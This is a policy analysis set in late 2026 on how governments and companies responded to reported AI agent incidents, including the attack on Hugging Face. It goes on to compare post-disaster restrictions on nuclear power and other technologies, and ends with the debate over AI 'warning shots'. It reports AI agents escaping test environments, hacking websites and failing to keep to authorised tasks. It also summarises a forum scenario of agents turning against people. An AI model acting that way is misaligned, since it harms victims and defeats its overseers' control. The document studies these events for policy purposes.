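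Governments depended on AI companies for much of what they knew. No public monitoring network detects escaped AI agents, whereas in 1986 a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union announced the accident. The victim of a break-in may notice it without knowing who is responsible. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

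### The United States

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so the United States is the provider state for their models. Its government mainly asked the companies for promises. On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with those four companies, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The same day the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

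The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do, set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee those teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the teams and auditors should be in place by the end of 2026 and that the committee should meet by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

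On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. The force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton had already rejected a pause on more advanced models, arguing that other countries would carry on without the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Trump made a similar argument about Chinese competitors.

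Clayton compared his plans to the early days of aviation, when the government promoted both flying and safety. His group likewise must keep America ahead in AI and deal with the technology's dangers. But the United States broke up its offshore drilling agency after Deepwater Horizon partly because the agency had both promoted and policed the industry, and Japan separated the same two roles in nuclear power after Fukushima.

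On 9 October the group told AI companies to report malfunctions immediately, according to Inshe.tv. The demand probably had little legal force, because eight days later Clayton was still considering whether to make such reports mandatory. But he insisted that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and can ask a court to enforce such demands. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

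Some states have stricter laws. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report the most serious safety incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Both states passed these laws before the attack on Hugging Face.

Congress had not passed a law in response to the incidents by early December, but it had several proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the government has more influence over new releases than the voluntary accord suggests, though holding back a new model is different from suspending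 one already in use.

House Republicans want to pass a lighter bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year. They have little time because Democrats won large majorities in both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll does not show how many were thinking of the agent incidents, since data centres were also a separate local issue.

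### The European Union

The EU's AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information.

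On 6 November the Commission sent more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month (Newpost.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026)). At that point the Commission had not announced any finding that either company had broken the law.

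A dispute over whether the AI Act covers these incidents could weaken the EU's case. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers conclude that it therefore does not apply. A Commission official told Euronews that it does apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx supports the Commission's position by noting that the exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions. An agent inside a working company's systems was arguably in such conditions, even though nobody had planned the test that way.

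The AI Act also lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, but a recall in Europe would not stop the developer from testing its next model in California, where a mistake could still affect a European website. Privacy regulators could suspend ChatGPT and DeepSeek over how the services handled their citizens' data, but user states have no equally direct way to stop an experiment in another country.

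The EU was loosening other AI rules at the same time. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, will not apply until December 2027 and August 2028. But since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That ban responded to abuse like the Grok images, not to the agent incidents.

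### Other countries

Inshe.tv describes a wave of strict new laws after the incidents, but many of its examples concern faked images and voices or children's use of chatbots. Some of the laws were also in preparation long before the incidents.

According to Inshe.tv, Italy introduced prison terms of up to five years, or eight if national security is at risk, for companies that fail to ensure the safety and human oversight of an AI system. Courts will presume that the system caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise. But an Italian law of September 2025 had already required the government to draft such offences within about a year. The incidents therefore did not prompt the work on these penalties, though they may have made them easier to defend.

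China had been preparing a general AI law before the summer. In the autumn it moved to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including agents. Export limits keep Chinese technology in the country but don't make agents safer, so they look more like part of its competition with the United States than a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

Australia's parliament held a hearing on the Medicare case. South Korea's general AI law had been in force since January 2026. Inshe.tv lists South Korea among the countries that tightened their rules, but names no Korean measure.

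| Jurisdiction | Response | Legal force | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary | Auditors due by 31 December |
| United States | Trade commission's demands for documents, October | Enforceable in court | Inquiry open |
| European Union | Requests for information, October and 6 November | AI Act, but its reach is disputed | Formal proceedings expected |
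| United Kingdom | Call for an international agreement, 30 November | None | Planned for the G20 in 2027 |
| Italy | Prison terms for unsafe AI systems | Criminal law | Planned since 2025 |
| China | Limits on exports of 23 technologies, autumn | Export rules | General AI law in preparation |
| Australia | Parliamentary hearing | None | No known restriction |
| South Korea | No known new measure | General AI law since January | No known restriction |

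### The companies' own pauses

AI companies restricted themselves more than any government restricted them. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models again, according to AP. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

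Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model and delayed training its next one by six weeks, according to Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days after training so that companies could test new models for safety.

These pauses delayed new models in every country at once, whereas a national suspension applies only within one country's borders. They covered training, testing and new releases, but customers could keep using the models already on sale. A company can also end its own pause at any time, and its competitors need not join in. British supermarkets similarly dropped GM ingredients while their government still supported the crops, but they were responding to customers who could shop elsewhere. Hugging Face, a victim of the tests, did not have the influence over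 OpenAI that those customers had over the supermarkets.

### The attack on a British ministry

On 26 November 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution but kept making payments. By 1 December it had found no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

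Four days after the attack, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that its speed and manner pointed to AI. In the same answer, he then said the government was confirming that AI had been used. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Downing Street was more cautious in its own statement, saying only that the evidence suggested this.

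The government had not named a suspect, the AI tools involved or the agency that made the assessment. It had not said whether people carried out the attack with help from AI or an agent acted alone. Speed is weak evidence on its own, because hackers have used fast automated tools for decades.

Burnham's claim was still plausible. He told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). But the agency had also said that these attacks exploited known weaknesses and that AI gave hackers no abilities they could not otherwise have had (IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, 2026). AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Even if the DWP's attackers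 used AI, they might have succeeded without it.

Burnham's main proposal was an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain would pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
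- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

This proposal fits the agent incidents better than it fits the DWP attack. Burnham was worried about AI systems that could build their successors without human control. The government's AI Security Institute had written to him about that danger over the weekend, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday. The attack brought public attention to a concern he and his advisers already had. Birkland describes advocates using disasters in much the same way.

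Burnham's domestic measures addressed the problem more directly. He ordered an investigation and a review of cyber defences in every department, and promised to pass a bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill did not cover government services such as the DWP's, and he offered only an amendment committing the government to review whether it should cover them.

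None of these measures would restrict AI developers in Britain. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, argued that the government should make transparency a condition of operating there (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

### Iran, refrigerators and the question of blame

Hackers also attacked refrigeration systems in European shops that autumn. In early October they disrupted refrigerators at about 700 French supermarkets, ruining food worth millions of euros and causing fires in about 15 places. In November they attacked food retailers in at least nine countries, along with three French regional blood banks, although blood supplies were not affected.

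Information Age reports that France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard of the October attacks and promised sanctions. Iran rejected the accusation as "baseless and hostile". Nobody has shown that the attackers used AI, though Claroty, a security company, said that a common AI tool could help someone exploit similar equipment in under half an hour.

The European Commission also detected an attack on its own systems on 22 October and later confirmed that AI had generated it, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU Commission confirms AI-generated cyber campaign, no staff-wide breach found*. A spokesman would not comment on who was behind it (Știrile ProTV's *Atacurile cibernetice se înmulțesc la nivel global*).

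| Attack | Role of AI | Suspect | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| French refrigerators | Not established | Iran, which denies it | Promise of sanctions |
| European Commission | Confirmed by the Commission | None named | Investigation, applications taken down |
| British ministry | Asserted by the prime minister, details unknown | None named | Reviews, cyber bill, call for an AI agreement |

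The refrigerator attacks did more physical damage than any known agent incident, but they led to a dispute with Iran and calls for more secure appliances. If investigators had blamed an AI agent for the same fires, European governments would have had to answer questions about its developer. An event therefore counts as an AI disaster only once officials or the public accept that AI was an important cause. When a reactor or an aircraft fails, everyone can see at once which technology was involved, even if the exact cause takes years to establish.

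Blaming AI does not guarantee a new AI policy. The European Commission was more definite than Downing Street about the role of AI, but it responded to the attack on its own systems mainly with technical measures. In early December, EU ministers did call for a global agreement on AI, though Nakanune.ru links this call to Amodei's warnings and to fears about encryption.

The agent incidents were easier to attribute because OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models were responsible. Companies may stop making such admissions if they lead to prosecution or a ban. A government that wants companies to report their failures promptly therefore has a reason to be lenient with those that do.

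### Were the incidents too small to test governments?

One explanation for the mild response is that the incidents did too little harm. Nobody is known to have died, and most victims were organisations whose systems soon worked again. According to Inshe.tv, Anthropic has proposed a law that would let courts stop a model that threatened to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. None of the known incidents came close to that. On this view, it is unsurprising that governments left AI models in use, just as they kept reactors running after a minor leak.

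The size of the harm cannot fully explain the national responses, because small harms have led to suspensions before. Italy stopped ChatGPT in 2023 after a data leak, and Brazil suspended Chevron's drilling over a small oil leak. In both cases, the regulator could act quickly against an activity within its own territory. Most governments had no such power over tests in American laboratories.

The other view is that the incidents show how governments will behave after something worse. Nearly all of them kept to their existing approaches. The Trump administration relied on voluntary promises, the EU applied a law it had already passed, and Britain turned to international diplomacy, as it had when it hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023. These responses differed in ways already visible before July. The size of the harm alone doesn't explain the differences, because it should have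 led to similarly weak responses everywhere.

That is reasonable evidence of governments' first steps but poor evidence of how far they would go. The United States was the last major country to ground the American-made 737 MAX, yet it stopped its deepwater drilling when oil reached its coast. No country had yet suffered comparable harm from an AI agent. Less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and neither the Super Intelligence Force nor the European Commission had reached its conclusions.

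## What predicts whether a country restricts a technology

Most research on why some countries restrict a technology after an accident and others keep it is about Fukushima. Much of it concludes that countries were more likely to give up nuclear power if its opponents had already organised and worked out an alternative. Such opposition explains lasting phase-outs fairly well, but not quick suspensions such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX and ChatGPT, which regulators ordered without any campaign for them.

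### Prior conflict in Germany, Japan and Canada

The most detailed evidence comes from newspapers. In *Behavioral and Institutionalist Perspectives on Preference Formation in a Contested Political Context* (2019), Rinscheid and three colleagues classified what politicians, companies and campaigners in three countries said about nuclear power. They later published the study as *Why Do Junctures Become Critical?* (2020).

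The researchers used discourse network analysis to compare how speakers clustered before and after the accident. For each statement, they recorded the speaker, the claim (for example, that nuclear power is safe), and whether the speaker agreed with it. They then linked speakers who took the same side on the same claims, so that people who argued alike formed clusters.

| | Canada | Germany | Japan |
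|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | The Globe and Mail | Süddeutsche Zeitung | The Japan News |
| Period | June 2009 to August 2013 | September 2010 to July 2011 | March 2010 to December 2012 |
| Articles | 45 | 313 | 200 |
| Statements | 187 | 1,203 | 566 |
| Leading figures who changed position | None | All ten in the pro-nuclear camp | One of ten |

Before the accident, Germany had two rival camps on nuclear power, and opponents outnumbered supporters. In Japan, almost everyone quoted belonged to the "nuclear village", a close network of ministries, power companies and manufacturers. Few Canadians discussed nuclear power in the national press, and most of those who did supported it.

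Within three days of Angela Merkel's decision to suspend the extension of reactor lifetimes, many of her allies had also expressed doubts about nuclear power. The ten most central figures in the German pro-nuclear camp all said that Fukushima had changed the conditions for nuclear power. In Japan, Prime Minister Naoto Kan said the same, but none of the other nine leading figures did, even though the study covered almost six months there and only four weeks in Germany.

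Rinscheid and colleagues argue that Merkel could change course because opponents of nuclear power had prepared an alternative and had enough support to defend it. She was also one of the few supporters of nuclear power who already shared some of its opponents' claims. *Crisis, Policy Discourse, and Major Policy Change* (Rinscheid 2015), an earlier comparison of Germany and Japan, similarly concludes that a crisis can bring major change when a minority coalition has proposals ready.

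A statement that Fukushima had changed the conditions is weak evidence that the speaker had a change of mind. The heads of the German power companies RWE and E.ON also said this while trying to slow Germany's nuclear phase-out. Ontario's state-owned power company said it too, but meant only that safety standards would rise. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether such statements reflect conviction or tactics.

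The choice of newspapers may also have exaggerated the contrast. The Japan News is the English edition of the Yomiuri Shimbun, which has supported nuclear power since the 1950s, while the Süddeutsche Zeitung leans left. Rinscheid and colleagues reply that a newspaper's bias should stay constant over time. Constant bias would not distort a comparison of one country before and after the accident, but it could still distort a comparison between countries.

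Japan had more opposition than these articles suggest. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, in *Comparing electricity transitions*, cite research showing that local protests kept more than half of Japan's planned reactors from getting a site. But Japanese opponents mostly fought individual plants, while German opponents had a party in parliament from 1983 and in the federal government from 1998. Prior conflict therefore seems to matter most once a party that can win office has adopted the alternative.

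### Did the paths part before the accident?

Cherp and colleagues compared German and Japanese electricity from 1970 onwards and concluded that they had diverged in the 1990s. Electricity demand levelled off in Germany but kept growing in Japan. Germany produced 75 to 90 per cent of its electricity from domestic sources, mainly coal and nuclear power, while Japan's share was 20 to 45 per cent. Japan built 15 reactors during the decade and Germany connected none.

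German manufacturers lost interest in nuclear power because they had no new plants to build, and Siemens sold its reactor business in 2001. Wind power, meanwhile, grew a hundredfold during the 1990s. The Social Democrats also had close ties to the coal industry, which competed with nuclear plants in a market that was no longer growing. The power companies that owned the reactors had few allies left when the Social Democrats and the Greens negotiated the first phase-out law.

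On this account, Fukushima changed German policy less than it seemed to, because Germany largely returned to its 2002 timetable. Japan's official plans for 2030 changed much more, according to figures collected by Cherp and colleagues.

| Nuclear output planned for 2030, billion kilowatt-hours | Plan of 2010 | Plan after Fukushima | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 84 | 0 | −84 |
| Japan | 537 | 213 to 234 | −303 to −324 |

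Whether Germany or Japan restricted nuclear power more depends on the measure. Germany made the firmer commitment, but Japan cancelled more planned output. Japan might never have reached its earlier target, however, which required 14 more reactors and would have supplied more than half of its electricity from nuclear power.

Events in the 1990s explain why the German nuclear industry was weak, but they did not make the 2011 exit inevitable. Germany still had to reverse its 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes, and an accident abroad was enough to bring that about because, as Rinscheid and colleagues describe, the opposition was ready. Cherp and colleagues deliberately left social movements out of their analysis, so their results cannot show that the anti-nuclear movement mattered less than coal or electricity demand.

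### Public opinion after Fukushima

Support for nuclear power fell in many countries, including several that kept it. In a WIN-Gallup International poll of 47 countries, taken within a month of the accident, 49 per cent of respondents favoured nuclear power, and 57 per cent said they had favoured it before. The drop is only a rough estimate because people often misremember their earlier opinions.

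Long-standing opposition to nuclear power seems to have mattered more than a sudden loss of support after the Fukushima accident. A CBS News poll reported by Hoffman and Durlak found that 43 per cent of Americans approved of building more reactors, down from 57 per cent in 2008, but the US government did not consider a phase-out. In Germany, two-thirds of people already opposed longer reactor lives in September 2010, six months before the accident.

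Within Canada, 56 per cent of people in Ontario supported nuclear power in March 2010, compared with 18 per cent in Quebec, according to polling cited by Rinscheid and colleagues. Ontario kept its reactors, while Quebec closed its only working one in December 2012. But the provinces differed in other ways too. Nuclear power supplied about half of Ontario's electricity, and the province was also phasing out coal. Quebec had abundant hydropower and faced a large bill for refurbishing an old plant.

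*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) covers 12 established democracies in the two years after the accident, using news agency reports, opinion surveys, laws, parliamentary records and newspaper editorials. It offers two hypotheses for others to test. The first is that an accident is more likely to change policy when intense protest agrees with public opinion and has major political allies. The second is that protest is more likely when opponents can draw on an existing debate and existing organisations.

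A leader who wants to restrict a technology may need political allies. In Japan, tens of thousands of people protested against nuclear power and Prime Minister Naoto Kan favoured phasing it out gradually, but he was losing control of his party and resigned in August 2011.

### Do democracies restrict more?

Makarin and colleagues found that the growth of nuclear power slowed much more in democracies than elsewhere after Chernobyl. A statistical comparison of 90 countries after Fukushima seems to contradict this finding. Countries with more "voice and accountability", meaning how freely citizens can choose their government, speak and organise, were less likely to change their nuclear programmes. But countries with more open media and more political stability were more likely to change them.

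The results may conflict partly because only about thirty countries had nuclear power stations. The others could change only their plans, which was much easier. Venezuela and Kuwait, for example, dropped plans for reactors after the accident, though neither was a full democracy. The United States and France, by contrast, had large nuclear industries to lose.

The two political measures also overlap, since common indexes of voice and accountability include press freedom. A statistical model that contains both estimates the effect of more voice while media openness stays the same. Few countries differ in voice but not in media openness, and the two effects can have opposite signs even when voice and media openness usually occur together. The negative result is therefore poor evidence that democracy as a whole discourages restrictions.

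The findings also depend on what counts as a change. The 90-country comparison lists China among the countries where Fukushima had no impact, although China approved no new reactors for 19 months. Counting that suspension, rather than only binding phase-outs, would add an undemocratic country to those that changed course.

Germany, Switzerland, Italy, Belgium and Taiwan were all democracies when they turned away from nuclear power, but so were most of the countries that kept their reactors. Democracy gives opponents ways to win a phase-out, such as elections and referendums, but does not make them likely to succeed. Democracy also did not make governments quicker to act against COVID-19.

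### Eight predictors tested

These studies and the other disasters suggest eight conditions that might make a restriction more likely. The marks in the table are judgements. "Success" means the condition broadly matches which countries restricted the technology, "failure" means it does not, and a dash means it hardly varied or there is too little evidence.

| Predictor | Nuclear power | GM crops | Offshore drilling | COVID-19 | 737 MAX and AstraZeneca vaccine | AI |
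|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior conflict and a ready alternative | Success | Success | Mixed | – | Failure | Failure |
| Low dependence on the technology | Mixed | Success | Failure | – | Mixed | – |
| Available substitutes | Mixed | Success | – | – | Mixed | – |
| Elections and party competition | Mixed | – | – | Failure | – | Failure |
| Few veto players, or access to referendums | Mixed | Failure | Failure | Mixed | – | Mixed |
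| No state ownership | Failure | – | Mixed | – | Failure | – |
| Perceived similarity to the place of the accident | Success | Mixed | Success | – | Mixed | Failure |
| Restrictions by other governments | Failure | Success | Failure | Success | Success | Mixed |

Prior conflict over a technology can help a country restrict it faster after a disaster. Opponents already have members, experts and a draft policy when the disaster makes people listen, and a government that changes sides can adopt their plan instead of inventing one. There are exceptions, even for nuclear power. Sweden had decided on a phase-out before Chernobyl and later abandoned it. Americans had fought over offshore drilling since a 1969 oil spill near Santa Barbara, California, but the 2010 moratorium mainly affected the Gulf of Mexico, where opposition was much weaker.

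Countries find it harder to give up a technology they depend on. This helps explain why France kept its reactors, and why European countries that rejected GM crops for their own fields kept importing GM animal feed. But China kept building reactors when it depended very little on nuclear power, and Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors despite depending on them heavily. Dependence also helps explain why the stoppage in American deepwater drilling was short, but not why it happened.

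A country can depend heavily on a technology and still give it up if it has a substitute. According to Hoffman and Durlak, renewables grew from 10 per cent of German electricity in 2005 to 20 per cent in 2011, so companies that expected to gain from the nuclear exit supported it. Denmark had other vaccines when it dropped AstraZeneca's. But Congo, with far fewer alternatives, also postponed its AstraZeneca campaign, and Japan let its reactors stand idle while it paid for imported fuel. A lack of substitutes has been better at predicting which restrictions governments later lift than which countries impose them.

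Elections make it risky to defend an unpopular technology when a rival party can win votes by opposing it. *Crisis and Essence of Choice* (Chien, 2014) compares Germany, France, Spain, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland, and uses elections, past experience and institutional setting to explain their responses. The Greens' success in Baden-Württemberg shows how an election can strengthen a phase-out. But most of the closures that French parties promised before the 2012 election never happened, and Japan elected a government that supported nuclear power. In the United States, many voters said AI had influenced their choice in November 2026, but a month later no government had suspended a model over the agent incidents.

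Veto players protect the existing rules, which in the EU meant keeping new GM crops off the market. Rinscheid and colleagues point out that German chancellors face many veto players, but in 2011 nearly all of them wanted the nuclear phase-out. An American judge blocked the drilling moratorium, but this did not get the rigs back to work. Where a minister or regulator could act alone, as with aircraft, there was often no one who could block the decision.

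Referendums let opponents bypass a government, but voters can change their minds during the campaign. Rinscheid and a colleague repeatedly surveyed more than 1,000 Swiss voters before the 2016 vote on closing reactors early. Many stopped supporting the proposal after hearing that Switzerland might have to import electricity from coal. The researchers attribute this partly to the asymmetric dominance effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar one look better. Voters found nuclear power more acceptable when they compared it with coal than when they compared it with renewables.

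State ownership is the least supported of the eight predictors, and it could make a restriction either more or less likely. A government that owns its nuclear plants loses money by closing them, but it avoids the compensation that Germany had to pay private owners. France and Italy both had state-owned nuclear industries when Chernobyl exploded, but France kept its plants and Italy closed them. China's large state-owned airlines were among the first to stop flying the 737 MAX.

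Perceived similarity depends on what people compare. After Chernobyl, the West German and Japanese governments could blame Soviet reactor design, as Cherp and colleagues note. They could not say the same of Fukushima, whose reactors were of American design. Yet similar engineering was evidently not enough to make the United States phase out any of its 23 reactors with the same type of containment as those that melted down.

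Hoffman and Durlak partly attribute the German response to historical ties with Japan that go back to German advisers there in the nineteenth century. A simpler reason is that Merkel, like the leaders of the Greens, stressed how technologically advanced Japan was. Hoffman and Durlak also cite a count of newspaper articles from the weeks around the accident. German papers ran 211 articles about German nuclear plants, while French papers ran 50 about French ones. The German coverage may have made the accident seem more relevant to Germans, but Germany also had more domestic news to report, including a reversal of government policy and a state election.

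Governments copied one another's lockdowns, aircraft bans and vaccine suspensions, all of which they could reverse within weeks. They were much less willing to copy Germany's nuclear exit or the American drilling moratorium. A government probably copies others most readily when it can easily reverse the decision and fears being the only one that failed to act.

The list omits whether an official already has the power to stop the product, which mattered for aircraft, vaccines and AI. The European responses to ChatGPT showed that this power makes a suspension possible but does not guarantee one. Studies of Fukushima pay less attention to it because permanently closing a whole industry usually requires parliament to act.

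### Why these predictors are uncertain

Several of these studies rely on the same German decision, so they are not independent evidence. Germany appears in both of Rinscheid's comparisons and in those by Hoffman and Durlak, Cherp and colleagues, and Chien (2014). The 90-country study also used Germany and Japan as its two detailed cases. If Germany was unusual in some way that nobody measured, all of these studies could be wrong for the same reason.

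Small comparisons also make false explanations easy to find. Suppose researchers compare one country that restricted a technology with two that did not, and look for a feature that only the first one has. If a coin toss decided whether each country had the feature, the chance of a perfect match would be

(1/2)³ = 1/8

Researchers who considered eight such features would therefore expect one of them to fit by luck. With three countries of each kind, the chance that any given feature fits by luck falls to 1/64. Real political conditions are not coin tosses, but researchers can think of far more than eight conditions to consider.

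*Policy Change or Policy Intractability in Post-Crisis Landscape?* (Chien 2013) compares three countries that kept their nuclear policies after Fukushima (the United States, France and India) with three that reversed theirs (Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy). Chien acknowledges choosing the countries by their responses, and partly because English-language material was available. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but the theory cannot then be tested on the same countries, because the researcher already knew the outcomes when looking for causes.

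A better test would use predictions that researchers wrote down before a disaster, but none of these studies did so. The table of eight predictors has the same weakness, since the predictors come partly from the cases they are tested against.

The outcomes have also changed. By late 2026, all three places that Chien classified as reversing their policies were moving back towards nuclear power. Rinscheid and colleagues warned that German opinion could swing back too, because so many politicians had followed Merkel's lead.

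In a study ending in 2013, Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy would be evidence for the predictive value of whichever conditions led them to restrict nuclear power, but by 2026 researchers would have to explain why those conditions did not last. Prior conflict helps explain why countries adopt restrictions, but energy supply is often more useful for explaining why the conditions behind them do not last, as it was in Ukraine, Armenia and Taiwan.

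## Would one AI disaster halt deployment everywhere?

A serious AI disaster would probably lead many governments to suspend the model involved, but a long halt in every country is unlikely. The United States could cut the whole world off from an American model with one order, as it briefly did in June 2026, but it could not make Chinese companies withdraw their models or delete copies that people had already downloaded.

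### The debate about warning shots

In debates about AI safety, a "warning shot" is a disaster in which AI does great harm but people survive and can respond. Most predictions about what would follow come from blog posts and online forums, and their writers are rarely specialists in politics.

The pseudonymous blogger lc (2022) predicted in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could blame a big technology company for millions of deaths. In lc's scenario, a company such as Google or Facebook sells AI agents that people install in critical infrastructure or military equipment. A group of these agents then openly turns against people. Politicians compete to condemn the company, which shuts down its AI research, and Congress creates a regulator like the one for medicines.

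The main reason lc gives is that people see a pandemic as a natural event, but can blame and punish an industry for a technological accident. lc cites Three Mile Island, after which regulation made new American reactors too expensive, but this is a weak precedent because American nuclear power was already in decline years before the accident. Deepwater Horizon is a better precedent. BP was an obvious culprit, and the US government imposed a moratorium on deepwater drilling within weeks, but lifted it less than five months later.

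Most of lc's argument concerns the United States. A reader called Bucky thought a large AI disaster would also lead to international agreements but smaller ones would not, and that smaller ones were more likely. Other supporters of a worldwide halt think it needs preparation. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready* urges people to get governments ready to act decisively, and cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down all large clusters of AI chips.

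Others expect responses to vary by country. Jackson Wagner, replying to lc, thought a disaster would end the most advanced projects, but that new ones would appear in other countries or in secret. To prevent this, he wrote, governments would have to suppress AI research at least as fiercely as they now oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. Another reader, TekhneMakre, pointed out that a company could move to a country with looser rules. lc conceded that banning the kind of AI behind one accident might not slow research much.

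The best reply to the patchwork view is that advanced AI depends on hardware that governments can control. A reader called anonymousaisafety argued that if anyone could build advanced AI on an old laptop, bans would fail, as bans on strong encryption have. But if it took specialised machines that only very large companies could afford, regulation would be "surprisingly effective". Training the most advanced models now takes huge data centres. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the best AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A developer can move its staff abroad much more easily than it can replace these suppliers. However, running a finished model takes far less hardware, so the argument applies more to training models than to using them.

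Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, expected governments to do very little. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, treated COVID-19 as a practice run. In early 2021 he advised colleagues to seek a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought this should be far easier than getting a ban on AI, because few people do the research and little money depends on it. By late 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved almost nothing.

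A disaster could even speed up AI development, according to *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

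International rivalry would strengthen arguments against halting deployment. In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff describes an arms race between the United States and China that neither is willing to slow. American companies warn that regulation would make the country fall behind. Rogoff finds this unconvincing and argues that racing ahead gains little because China has repeatedly copied or stolen American breakthroughs.

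Critics of Soares pointed out that COVID-19 is only one example. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, passed on the counterargument that governments can handle one problem well and an easier one badly, so there might still be a 10 per cent chance of a sensible response. Another reader cited stronger government action after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and before the feared "Y2K" computer failures of 2000.

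COVID-19 is also a poor test of what happens after a disaster with a clear cause, because nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory. Governments have responded to gain-of-function research to some extent, but unevenly. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it, though other countries had hardly co-ordinated with the US.

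Changing people's minds about the worst dangers may be harder than getting a product suspended. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2024) cites a study of AI sceptics who would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent, even after AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. But regulators grounded the 737 MAX without believing that aircraft posed a comparable danger.

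Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger thought a warning shot could either delay or hasten advanced AI. He expected one to put the world on a safe course only if the world was already very close to that course. Research on Fukushima broadly supports this view, since lasting nuclear phase-outs came mostly where opponents had prepared them before the accident.

### How stopping AI differs from closing a reactor

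A reactor generates power in one place under one government, so closing it ends the supply there for good. But an AI company can run its model on servers in one country for customers in a hundred others, so governments might halt the company's work, the servers that run the model, or customers' use of it.

| What stops | Who can order it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Use in one country | That country's government | Use everywhere else |
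| Supply by one company | The company or its home government | Rival services and downloaded copies |
| Training of new models | Governments with power over developers, data centres or chips | Use of existing models |

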